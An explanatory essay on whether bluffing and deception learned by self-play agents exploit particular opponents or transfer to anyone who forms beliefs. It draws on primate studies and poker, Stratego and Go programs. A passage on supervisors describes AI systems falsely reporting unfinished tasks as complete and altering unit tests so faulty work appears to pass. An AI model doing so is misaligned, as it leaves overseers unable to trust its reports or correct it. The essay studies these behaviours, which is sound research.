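# Does deception learned in self-play exploit particular AI opponents or work on anyone who holds beliefs?

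## What the two explanations claim and how to tell them apart

Self-play trains a program to play games or negotiate by pitting it against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the behaviour of a program (the "agent") towards whatever earns more numerical reward. In games with hidden information, agents trained this way often learn to bluff, conceal what they hold and send misleading messages, although nobody programmed them to. There are two explanations of what such an agent has learned. It may have learned to exploit quirks of the programs it trained against, in which case little would carry over to people. Or it may have learned methods of misleading that work on anything that forms beliefs from evidence, including people.

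A single bluff shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose two copies of an agent play a simple card game. The pot holds 2 chips, and one copy has the worst card and may bet 2 more. If the other copy folds, the bluffer wins the 2 chips in the pot. If the other copy calls, the bluffer loses the 2 it bet. When the other copy folds with probability f, the bluff earns 2f − 2(1 − f) = 4f − 2 chips on average, so it is profitable when f is above one half. If the other copy folds 80% of the time during training, the bluff earns 1.2 chips on average, the algorithm reinforces it, and by the end of training the agent bluffs routinely in this spot.

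The other copy may fold because its network has an odd blind spot, and a bet of exactly 2 chips at this point triggers a fold for reasons unrelated to what the bet suggests about the cards. Or it may have learned over thousands of deals that big bets usually come with good cards, and it folds because the bet is evidence of a good hand. The reward is 1.2 chips in both cases, and the algorithm learns only from the reward, so it can't distinguish between them.

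### What counts as deception

The target is whoever the deceiver is trying to mislead, which can be a program, a language model or a person. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to get some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give three conditions for deception, drawing on biologists' work on animal signals. A signal is deceptive when the target's response benefits, or could benefit, the sender, the response is reasonable given what the target now believes, and that belief differs from what the sender believes.

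Chen and colleagues leave intention out of their conditions because nobody can yet establish it for a machine, and even the reasoning that a language model writes out may not reflect what drives its answer. Many philosophers would require it, since they hold that a deceiver must mean the other party to accept something false. The drawback of leaving it out is that a program can meet all three conditions without our knowing how it works inside, which is what the two explanations disagree about.

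The condition about a reasonable response also requires the target to act on a belief. If the copy in the card game folds to the bet because of a blind spot, it isn't acting on a belief, so the agent has exploited it without deceiving it. The same may be true of some behaviour that looks like learned deception.

Two methods of misleading are common. False signalling means sending a message or making a move that the target will read as evidence for something untrue, as in a bluff. Selective disclosure means revealing only the true facts that lead the target to a convenient conclusion, as when a car seller mentions the new engine but not the rust. Silence can have the same effect. Selective disclosure is harder to catch than a false signal because every statement in it is true.

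### What each explanation predicts

An opponent-specific exploit is behaviour that wins because of a flaw or habit of one target and fails on targets that lack it. If the agent has learned one, its advantage should collapse when it faces a new target, unless that target has the same flaw or habit. A program from another run of the same training recipe may well share it, a program of a different design probably lacks it, and a person almost certainly lacks it.

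Belief manipulation means acting so that a target forms or keeps a false belief that benefits the actor. If the agent has learned this, its success should depend much more on whether the target notices the agent's signal and treats it as evidence than on how the target is designed. A poker bluff, for example, should work on a person who thinks big bets mean good cards but gain nothing from a program that ignores bets and folds on a coin flip.

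An experimenter can also keep the same target but make the agent's bet less credible, for instance by telling the target that the agent bluffs constantly. Deception that manipulates beliefs should then weaken as the target's trust in the bet falls, while deception that exploits a blind spot triggered by the betting sequence should keep working.

In practice, the predictions are less clear-cut because some deception fits both explanations. A target may form beliefs from evidence but trust one sort of message far more than it should, and an agent may learn to send that sort. The agent is then changing the target's beliefs by exploiting a quirk in how it forms them. This deception will carry over to any target with the same weakness, and people could share a weakness just as copies of a program do. Another mixed case is an agent that knows its target's learning rule and uses it to steer the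 target's beliefs, since the rule is particular to that target.

A failure to deceive new opponents is also ambiguous. Copies of an agent that train together can settle on private conventions, so that a bet of 2 chips signals a strong card to them but nothing in particular to a stranger. An agent that deceives through these conventions may have learned a good deal about misleading others and still fail against anyone who doesn't know those conventions.

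A third possibility is that the agent has learned an equilibrium strategy, one from which no player gains by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses, such a strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and in poker it includes bluffs. An agent that follows it will hold up against unfamiliar programs and people without finding anyone's flaws or estimating anyone's beliefs, so good results against people do not by themselves establish belief manipulation. Tests against gullible targets are more informative. An agent that tracks beliefs should bluff more against a target that falls for bluffs, while an agent playing a fixed equilibrium bluffs at the same rate against everyone and gains only from its opponents' mistakes.

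### The same argument about primates

Researchers studying animal behaviour had much the same dispute decades earlier. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) gathered 75 records in which an animal took an act it normally uses honestly and used it in an unusual context, where a familiar companion was likely to misread it in a way that benefited the animal. In one, a baboon fleeing an aggressor stood alert and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group, although nothing was there. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. In another, a female spent 20 minutes edging about two metres to a place behind a rock, where the leading male could see her back but not that she was grooming a younger male. Whiten and Byrne thought that a rule based only on her own view, such as "move until I can't see him", could not explain her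 posture, which fitted what *he* could see.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, agreed that primates mislead one another but denied that reports of this show any grasp of what others think. Chance, learned association or reasoning about visible cues could also produce the behaviour. In one of her examples, a female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then grabbed his antelope carcass and ran. She may have planned this, or she may have learned that snatching food from animals lying down goes unpunished. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, had already pointed out that a deceiver wants the other animal to behave in a certain way. A reward that follows that behaviour can therefore shape a deceiver that has no notion of belief, and the chips in the card game are such a reward.

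More records did not settle whether the mental explanation was right. Byrne and Whiten's later catalogue, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), found more tactical deception in baboons, and especially in chimpanzees, than the amount of research on each group would predict. But Heyes argued that more cases help only if each one favours the mental explanation over its rivals. This applies strongly to self-play, where a million successful bluffs against copies of the agent are still one kind of evidence.

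Her remedy was the transfer test, in which the experimenter trains an animal on one set of cues, changes the cues, and sees whether the behaviour still follows the underlying fact. She also showed how such a test can mislead. In an experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, two trainers pointed at different containers and chimpanzees chose between them. One trainer had hidden the food and the other had been out of the room. Two of the four animals learned to follow the trainer who knew where the food was. The experimenters then kept both trainers in the room and put a paper bag over the head of one. The animals performed at chance at the start of these new trials, so they had probably just learned a new rule about bags. But their average accuracy over all 30 trials was about as high as before, which made it look as if they understood that seeing leads to knowing. An agent that keeps learning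 during a test can also seem to understand something it doesn't, so the experimenter has to either freeze its learning or count only its first encounters with a new target.

### Cross-play

For programs, the simplest transfer test is cross-play: testing an agent against opponents from other training runs, which it never met in training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a measurement. They ran one training experiment several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's chance choices. Each run produced a player 1 and a player 2 that had learned together. The researchers then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and entered the results in a square matrix, each entry being the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. Pairs that had trained together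 lie on the diagonal and strangers lie everywhere else. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other entries, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

All the agents moved on a grid and saw only part of it. In laser tag, an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sent the victim back to a starting position. In the gathering game, the agents picked apples. In the pathfinding game, both agents scored once they had both reached their destinations.

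| Game | Trained together (D) | Strangers (O) | Proportional loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smaller map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

On the larger laser-tag map, pairs of agents that had not trained together lost almost three quarters of their reward, even though their training had been identical. The loss nearly disappeared where one agent's success hardly depended on what the other did. This supports the exploit explanation in a general way, because it shows how closely an agent's learned behaviour can fit the partner it trained with.

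This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, though, because none of the games required deception and the entries add both players' rewards. A low figure in laser tag therefore means that the two strangers scored fewer tags between them, not that an agent stopped beating its opponent.

The loss also depended on which opponents the agents trained against. When Lanctot and colleagues trained each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones, the loss fell to 5.5% on the smaller map and 15.0% on the larger. They also used a six-card version of poker to compare their method with an older self-play method that trains against an average of past play. The older method came closer to equilibrium, while theirs won more from a set of fixed opponents. They suggested that the older method computes a safe equilibrium and theirs learns to recognise flaws in weaker play. If so, the choice of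 self-play method can determine which sort of strategy agents learn, even within the same game.

The work described so far is old by machine-learning standards and used small networks trained from scratch. Language-model agents start with a great deal of general knowledge, so one might expect them to depend less on the opponents they train against. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent in Minecraft, in two-minute contests between teams of two. The system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and its network stayed fixed. Only text changed between episodes: the team's tactics, a list of causes and effects in the game, and a guess at the other team's plan. The system played a copy of itself for 20 episodes, and the researchers tested it against scripted opponents every five episodes.

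In Mushroom War, where each team mostly tends its own patch, self-play improved the average points difference against the scripted teams from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In Dash & Dine, where the choice of what to cook depends on which crops the rivals take or destroy, self-play worsened the difference from 3 to −5.2 over 20 episodes. Schipper and colleagues concluded that the system had overfitted to its own strategies.

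A companion experiment gave a similar result. After five episodes against one scripted team, the system finished an average of 1.53 points ahead when it played that team again and 2.84 points behind when it played a different one. It still did better against the different team than it had in its first episode with no experience, so part of what it had learned was generally useful.

The study is small, with three repeats of each experiment, and it measured points rather than deception. But a false announcement could have misled a team's rivals, because each team's actions go out as chat messages that the rivals can see, and the system uses the rivals' chat to guess their plan.

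Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, found what looks like the opposite. They trained versions of a small open language model on six games against a random mover, the model itself, or a search program (which plays out possible continuations before it moves) at several strengths. They then tested each version against a random mover, a strong search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The self-play version had the highest average win rate and won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4. They attribute this to the training data, since an evenly matched opponent produces varied games with a balance of good and bad moves, whereas a lopsided match repeats the same few sequences.

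The two results are compatible. Self-play can teach general skills, such as harvesting mushrooms efficiently or seeing a threat in Connect Four, along with habits that work only with the training partner. In four of the six games in the second study, both players can see everything, so the average across all six is weak evidence about bluffing in the other two, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. Whether learned deception is a general skill or a habit that works only with the training partner is a separate question, and a win rate is a poor way to answer it.

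### How much of the gain survives

Go back to the card game. The trained agent gets its training target to fold 80% of the time and new targets 50% of the time. An untrained agent, which bets at random moments, gets either kind of target to fold 40% of the time, because everybody folds now and then. The proportional loss is (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%, and it sounds as though most of the skill survived. But training added 40 percentage points against the training target and only 10 against the new ones. The share of gain retained is the advantage over an untrained agent against new targets, divided by the same advantage against training targets:

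share of gain retained = (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 25%

So three quarters of what the agent learned was of no use outside training.

Another defect of the proportional loss is that it depends on the units. By the earlier formula, fold rates of 80%, 50% and 40% are worth 1.2, 0 and −0.4 chips per bluff. Measured in chips, the proportional loss is (1.2 − 0) / 1.2, or 100%, which would suggest that nothing survived. The share of gain retained is 0.4 / 1.6, or 25%, the same as when measured in fold rates.

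The untrained agent has to face each kind of target separately, because some targets fold more easily than others. Suppose the new targets fold to the untrained agent 70% of the time and to the trained one 75% of the time. The 75% success rate looks close to the original 80%, but training added only 5 points, compared with 40 against the original targets, so the share retained is 5 / 40, or 12.5%. Without an untrained agent, the share can't be calculated, however high the win rate. The share is also unreliable when training added little against the original targets, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. It measures only how much of the gain survives, and an equilibrium strategy could retain as large a share as belief manipulation does.

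### Which new targets

New targets differ in how far they stand from the training opponents. In order of distance:

1. A program from another training run, with the same design and recipe and a different seed. It shares most of the training opponent's flaws, so failure here is strong evidence of overfitting and success is weak evidence of anything.
2. Another kind of model, for example a search program where the agent trained against neural networks, or a language model from a different developer.
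3. A person playing the game.
4. A person supervising the system, meaning someone who gives it work, reads its reports and decides whether to approve, correct or retrain it.

Some agents train on stand-ins for people: simulated users, models of human choice, or reward models (programs that predict how a person would rate an answer). These programs imitate people more or less well, but they have flaws of their own. Moving from a stand-in to real people therefore changes the target, just as moving from one AI opponent to another does.

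A player and a supervisor both have human weaknesses, but they expect different things from an AI. The player knows that the rules allow bluffing and discounts every bet accordingly. Suppose the player thinks the agent always bets with a strong card and bets half the time with a weak one. If strong and weak cards are equally likely, a bet raises the player's estimate of a strong card from 50% to 67%. A supervisor who reads "the task is complete" usually takes it as a report from something built to help. If the supervisor thinks the system always reports finished work and falsely reports unfinished work as finished one time in 20, the message raises the supervisor's estimate that the task is finished from 50% to 95%. A false signal therefore moves the supervisor much further than the player, even when the sender is no more skilled.

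Card players and supervisors also have different ways to check for deception. A player can learn from repeated hands, and the cards are often revealed at the end, but during a hand the player can do little except judge the bet. A supervisor may never see the truth revealed this way and may have hundreds of reports to get through, but can read logs, repeat the task, ask for proof or put the same question to a second system. An agent that bluffs people well at cards could therefore do better or worse against its supervisors, and its card play alone isn't enough to tell which. Chen and colleagues mention models that alter unit tests, the small automatic checks on a piece of code, so that faulty work appears to pass. That can fool a supervisor who looks only at the result, but not one who runs the original tests again.

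## Poker and Stratego: bluffing learned without human games

Programs that learned poker or the board game Stratego only by playing against themselves have beaten some of the world's best human players, and they bluffed in those matches. Because the programs had never trained against people, these matches are the clearest evidence that bluffing learned in self-play can work on people. They are weaker evidence about why it works, because an equilibrium strategy could win the same matches without any skill at steering beliefs.

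### Why a balanced bluff works on anyone

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one player, the bettor, may bet 100 more. The bettor has either a strong hand that beats anything the target could hold or a weak hand that loses to everything, and bluffs once for every two bets with a strong hand. The target must call or fold. If the target always calls, the bettor wins 200 chips with each strong hand (the pot plus the call) and loses 100 with each bluff, for a total of 300 over three bets. If the target always folds, the bettor takes the 100-chip pot three times, which is also 300. The bettor therefore averages 100 chips per bet however often the target calls.

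A target who calls risks 100 chips to win 200 and succeeds one time in three, so calling and folding are worth the same. For a bet of b into a pot of P, this holds when bluffs make up b / (P + 2b) of all bets. The target should fold b / (P + b) of the time, here one half, so that bluffs earn nothing on average.

Now suppose the bettor notices that a particular target folds 70% of the time. Each bluff wins 100 chips seven times in ten and loses 100 three times in ten, so it earns 40 on average, and the bettor should bluff with every weak hand. Against a target who folds only 30% of the time, the same strategy loses 40 chips per bluff on average.

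The table below also includes the strong hands. It shows the bettor's average chips per hand, assuming that strong and weak hands are equally common and that the bettor bets every strong one. The balanced bettor bluffs with half the weak hands and gives up the pot with the other half.

| Bettor's habit | Target folds 70% | Target folds 50% | Target folds 30% | Target knows the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
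| Never bluffs | 65 | 75 | 85 | 50 |
| Balanced | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluffs | 85 | 75 | 65 | 50 |

Always bluffing is an opponent-specific exploit. It earns 10 chips more than balanced bluffing against a target who folds too much and 10 fewer against one who calls too much. A target who knows the habit calls every bet and cuts the bettor's average to 50 chips. Never bluffing can also be exploited, because a target who knows that habit folds to every bet. A balanced bettor never collects the extra 10 chips, but no target can push its average below 75.

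John von Neumann proved in 1928 that strategies like this exist in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a result known as the minimax theorem. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the other does. If the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in the better seat, a player who uses this strategy does not lose on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player picks each option with equal probability and breaks even on average against any opponent. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit because people make mistakes that lose chips against it, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff. It gains from these mistakes without looking for them. The guarantee against losing on average covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't hold with three or more players or when both sides can gain from the same outcome.

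### How self-play finds the balance

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus both learned through versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays a hand against itself, then works out how much better or worse each action it rejected would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its "regret", and in later hands chooses actions with high regret more often.

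In the example above, suppose the copy folds 70% of the time early in training. Bluffing earns 40 chips, so regret builds up for not bluffing and bluffs become more common. More bluffs make calling profitable, so the copy builds up regret for folding and calls more. Then bluffing loses chips and becomes rarer again. Each strategy keeps changing in response to the other, but in two-player zero-sum games their averages over all of training converge to an equilibrium.

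This guarantee bears on the worry that a self-play agent learns only its partner's quirks. If one copy folds too often, it loses chips, so training teaches the other copy to exploit the habit and the first to drop it. Training in the laser-tag experiment, where agents lost much of their reward when playing with agents they had not trained with, had no such guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm keeps checking the alternatives, and only for the game the program actually solves. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to visit even once, so a program has to solve a simplified version and fill in what it leaves out.

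### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes the three parts of Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The first is a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bet sizes as identical. The second recalculates the strategy for the later part of each hand in finer detail during play. The third runs overnight and adds responses to bet sizes missing from the blueprint.

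The second part raised the question of what to assume about the opponent. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had played according to the program's own blueprint, in effect that they faced a copy of themselves. Brown and Sandholm compared this "unsafe" method with a "safe" one, which ensures that the recalculated strategy leaves the opponent no better off, whatever the opponent does. They tested both on three smaller versions of poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to the strongest possible opponent than a perfect strategy would. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being a forced bet at the start of each hand.

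| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalculation | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe (opponent is a copy) | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe (any opponent) | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Assuming the opponent is a copy worked very well in the small game but made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable in the large one. The safe method helped in all three games. So programs can overfit to themselves in poker too. Self-play doesn't prevent this, and Libratus avoided it because its designers took precautions.

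Results against other programs can hide the problem. When Brown and Sandholm removed rare actions from the later rounds of the blueprint, it went from losing 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the previous leading program to winning 18. The margins of error are large (15 and 21), but Brown and Sandholm report that removing rare actions generally helps against programs that don't adjust. It also makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. The full version of Libratus kept rare actions in the later rounds.

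In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The prize money was $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 depended on how far each outperformed the weakest of the four, so they had reason to try hard. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat all four individually. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. That calculation assumes the hands are independent, which isn't quite right for people who study their opponent between sessions, but the margin is large enough to allow for some error.

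*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown recalls giving the professionals a daily log of the cards that Libratus had held in every hand. Players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. The professionals could therefore count how often Libratus bluffed and in which situations, but they still lost.

Brown says Libratus also made "overbets", sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, whereas people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. A professional with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether the bet was a bluff. The decision is hard because, by the formulas above, up to 49.8% of a balanced bettor's $10,000 bets into a $100 pot can be bluffs, which leaves the target almost completely uncertain about what the bet means. Yet the target should call with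 only about 1% of the hands that can beat a bluff. Real hands are more complicated, but the larger the bet, the more bluffs a balanced bettor can include. Brown says that professionals had mostly ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, and that the bets became much more popular after the match.

Libratus learned from its opponents in a limited way. Each night it picked some of the professionals' most common bet sizes that were far from any in its blueprint, and computed responses to them. Brown and Sandholm stress that these responses were meant to be sound against any opponent. They avoided modeling the professionals' mistakes, because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit a mistake becomes exploitable itself.

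We can't calculate from the match what share of the gain was retained, because no untrained program played the same professionals. But the match does show that a strategy learned in self-play kept enough of its strength against unfamiliar opponents to beat four specialists who were looking for its weaknesses.

### Pluribus and the limits of the guarantee

Most poker games have more than two players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe Pluribus, which they built for six-player tables. It too learned from self-play without human data. They tested it in 2019 in two formats, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

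In the first format, one copy of Pluribus played five people at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track their habits. The professionals split $50,000 based on their results. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI, where Brown worked by then, estimated this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

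These results are less certain than the Libratus one. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that reduces the effect of luck, and one-tailed tests of whether Pluribus was winning gave p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. A two-sided 95% interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97, so it just includes zero. The separate result against Elias was significant at the 5% level, but the one against Ferguson was not. The win rate in the first format stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, though, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could keep exploiting.

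The first format is also the better test of whether the strategy carries over to people, because Pluribus faced five humans at once. In the second format, four of each copy's five opponents were other copies of Pluribus, much as in training.

No theorem predicted that Pluribus would win. With more than two players, a game can have many incompatible equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any of the infinitely many even spacings is an equilibrium. If three players each choose a position from a different even spacing, they may end up bunched together even though each followed an equilibrium. Players can also hurt someone without gaining anything themselves, for instance when one bad player's mistakes all benefit the same opponent. Regret minimisation is also not guaranteed to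 converge to an equilibrium with three or more players.

The success of Pluribus is therefore an experimental result about poker. It may have succeeded partly because most players fold early, which soon reduces many six-player hands to two players, and because the rules forbid alliances. In games that reward alliances, such as Diplomacy, agents trained by self-play can settle on conventions that people don't share.

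Its search probably helped too. When Pluribus looked ahead during a hand, it let each opponent choose among four strategies: Pluribus's own blueprint, and versions of the blueprint that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced plan would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favoured balanced ones. Brown and Sandholm contrast Pluribus with programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which beat top players at first but lost once people had gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because those programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

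### An agent trained to exploit weak players

Libratus and Pluribus gave up the extra 10 chips in the first table in exchange for safety. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes an agent that tries to win them. It reads a record of the earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play accordingly.

They used two games small enough to solve. Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and each player gets one. Leduc hold'em has six cards, two betting rounds and a shared card. In one Kuhn equilibrium strategy, a player whose opponent has just passed always bets with a king and bets one time in three with a jack. The player therefore makes one bluff for every three bets with a king, a lower ratio than in the earlier example because the bet is only half the pot.

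AlphaExploitem trained against three groups of opponents: strong earlier versions of itself, a varied collection of other earlier versions, and scripts that imitate typical bad players. One script, the "maniac", raises almost every time it can in Leduc, and another, the "calling station", always calls. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent against these scripts and others it had not trained against. They also tested the same trained agent without access to the record of earlier hands. The results below are in big blinds per hand. The last column is the average that a perfect exploiter with full knowledge of each script would win, calculated from their figures for the individual scripts.

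| Test | AlphaExploitem | Same agent, no record | Equilibrium strategy | Perfect exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, scripts from training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new scripts | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, scripts from training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new scripts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, the agent won at least twice as much as the equilibrium strategy against the same scripts, and its winnings fell by about half when it could not see earlier hands. Its lead over the equilibrium strategy was 0.69 against scripts from training and 0.63 against new ones, so it kept about 90% of its lead. In Kuhn poker, the lead fell from 0.30 to 0.06, so it kept only about 20%. This was partly because the new Kuhn scripts were harder to exploit, and two of them played close to equilibrium. But the agent also won only about half of what a perfect exploiter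 could have won against them, compared with over 90% against the training scripts.

AlphaExploitem lost slightly to the equilibrium strategy in Leduc. So in these small games, learning to exploit weak players barely hurt its play against a strong one.

No people took part, and all but one of the scripts played the same way throughout. The exception, one of the new Kuhn scripts, switched every 50 hands between playing like a maniac and never betting or calling. None of the opponents changed their play in response to what the agent did, as a person might. It's also unclear how much of the agent's improvement came from bluffing. In Leduc, the largest gains came against scripts that bet and raised far too much. Such players are beaten mostly by calling them with decent hands, so the agent may have improved most at catching bluffs. Murgoci and colleagues report winnings but not how often the agent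 bluffed each script, so their results don't show whether it bluffs more against opponents that fall for it.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then moves them one at a time, trying to capture the other side's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Players bluff by moving a weak piece as though it were a strong one, or by leaving a valuable piece where the opponent is unlikely to expect it. There are 1,326 possible two-card poker hands but more than 10^33 possible arrangements of a Stratego army, too many for the techniques that worked in poker.

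DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego from about 5.5 billion games of self-play and won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this was weak evidence of its strength against top players, since most of them had left the site and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have an interest in this comparison, but the championship results support them.

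Their own program, Ataraxos, has three components:

- **Policy.** One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves and estimates who is winning. Both learned from about 163 million games of self-play.
- **Belief.** A further network looks at what a player can see and estimates which hidden piece is which.
- **Search.** Before each move, the program draws possible enemy armies from the belief network, plays each candidate move forward against them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well.

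During training, Sokota and colleagues pulled the networks towards random play, strongly at first and then gradually less. When they weakened the pull too fast, the program improved quickly and then stalled, and its play often became predictable and easy to exploit. As in poker, the program had to keep its strategy mixed to be robust against unfamiliar opponents.

The belief network learned only from self-play. The training games recorded what every hidden piece was, so the network's guesses could be checked, but copies of Ataraxos played both sides. Against a person, the network therefore estimates which pieces a copy would have in that position. Sokota and colleagues trained the network with dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network, to help it cope with positions that people reach but copies don't. The program has no other adjustment for human opponents.

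In one experiment, they rated versions of the program by their results against a fixed opponent, using the Elo scale from chess. The move network alone scored 2095, and the full search, which includes a penalty for straying far from what the move network would do, scored 2218. When they removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, far below the move network alone. They think this happens because the search uses the move network to play both sides, so without the penalty it overfits to that network's peculiarities and fails against other opponents. The learned beliefs mattered less, since replacing them with beliefs appropriate to a random opponent lowered the full search's rating only to 2148.

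Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, or 85% counting draws as half wins. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeat any trick that worked. He received $1,000 for playing, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the games were independent, an even match would produce a result this lopsided less than three times in 10,000. Sokota and colleagues note that the games weren't independent, since Niemeijer changed his approach as he went. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos played 40 games against attendees and won 38.

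Sokota and colleagues also collected players' comments on Ataraxos's style. Players said it used some bluffs more sparingly than people do and used others that people consider far too risky. They found it hard to identify its pieces from how they moved, and found its starting arrangements less predictable than human ones. One would expect several of these impressions from a well-mixed strategy. But nobody counted the bluffs on either side, so the comments can't show that Ataraxos bluffs more than people or that its bluffs succeed more often.

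### Robustness or manipulation?

One could object that none of this shows any skill at manipulating beliefs. The complete equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker fits in a table of about two dozen numbers. A machine can bluff perfectly by looking up, for example, that it should bet a jack one time in three after a pass, and nobody would say it has any idea what its opponent thinks. Larger programs might be doing the same thing. Pluribus and Ataraxos play fixed strategies that contain nothing about the particular person they are playing, and Libratus comes close to that.

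The belief network in Ataraxos doesn't answer the objection, because it estimates the opponent's pieces, while a deceiver needs to estimate what the opponent believes about the deceiver's own pieces. The program can also win without the network. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side and more bluffing, the belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so Sokota and colleagues entered the policy alone. The policy won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, although the series against the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, was close (26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws).

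The reply is that the bluffs work only because the target treats bets as evidence, as belief manipulation predicts. In the first table, the never-bluffer falls from 75 chips to 50 against a target who works out that every bet means a strong hand and folds. Balanced bluffing restores the lost 25. Against a target who folds on a coin flip, all three habits earn 75, so bluffing adds nothing.

When the target folds half the time, a bluff earns nothing on average, while a strong hand earns 150 because the target sometimes calls. Bluffs help by limiting how much the target can learn from a bet. As in the earlier example of the card player, a bet raises the estimated chance of a strong hand only from 50% to 67%, and even a perfectly rational target can't infer more than that. Pluribus does this balancing explicitly. It works out how it would act with every hand it could hold, balances its actions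 across all of them, and only then looks up the action for the hand it has. In that sense it models its target, but as an ideal reasoner who knows its strategy rather than as a particular opponent.

I think the reply succeeds in showing that these bluffs act on beliefs, but it also shows how limited the effect is.

The target's estimate of 67% is correct, since two thirds of the bets come from strong hands. Each successful bluff still meets Chen and colleagues' three conditions for deception: the bettor benefits, the fold is reasonable, and the bettor knows the hand is weak while the target thinks it is probably strong. Bluffing fits Park and colleagues' definition less well, because that definition requires systematically causing false beliefs, and the target's beliefs are accurate over many hands.

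The daily logs from the Libratus match support the same conclusion. If its wins had depended on the professionals misjudging how often it bluffed, a full record of its cards should have helped them a great deal, but they still lost heavily. The skill that carried over to human opponents was mainly staying unreadable. An agent skilled at manipulating particular targets would also bluff more often against people who fold too much. Pluribus and Ataraxos can't do this because their strategies are fixed, and Libratus was designed to avoid it. AlphaExploitem might do it, but it has played only against programs.

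## Go: a strategy that beats one program and loses to amateurs

KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, that beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses to beginners. The adversary wins by steering KataGo into a mistake that a novice could avoid. Several other Go programs make the same mistake, so the exploit works on them too.

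Go is a two-player zero-sum game, like two-player poker, but KataGo's training comes with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium strategy.

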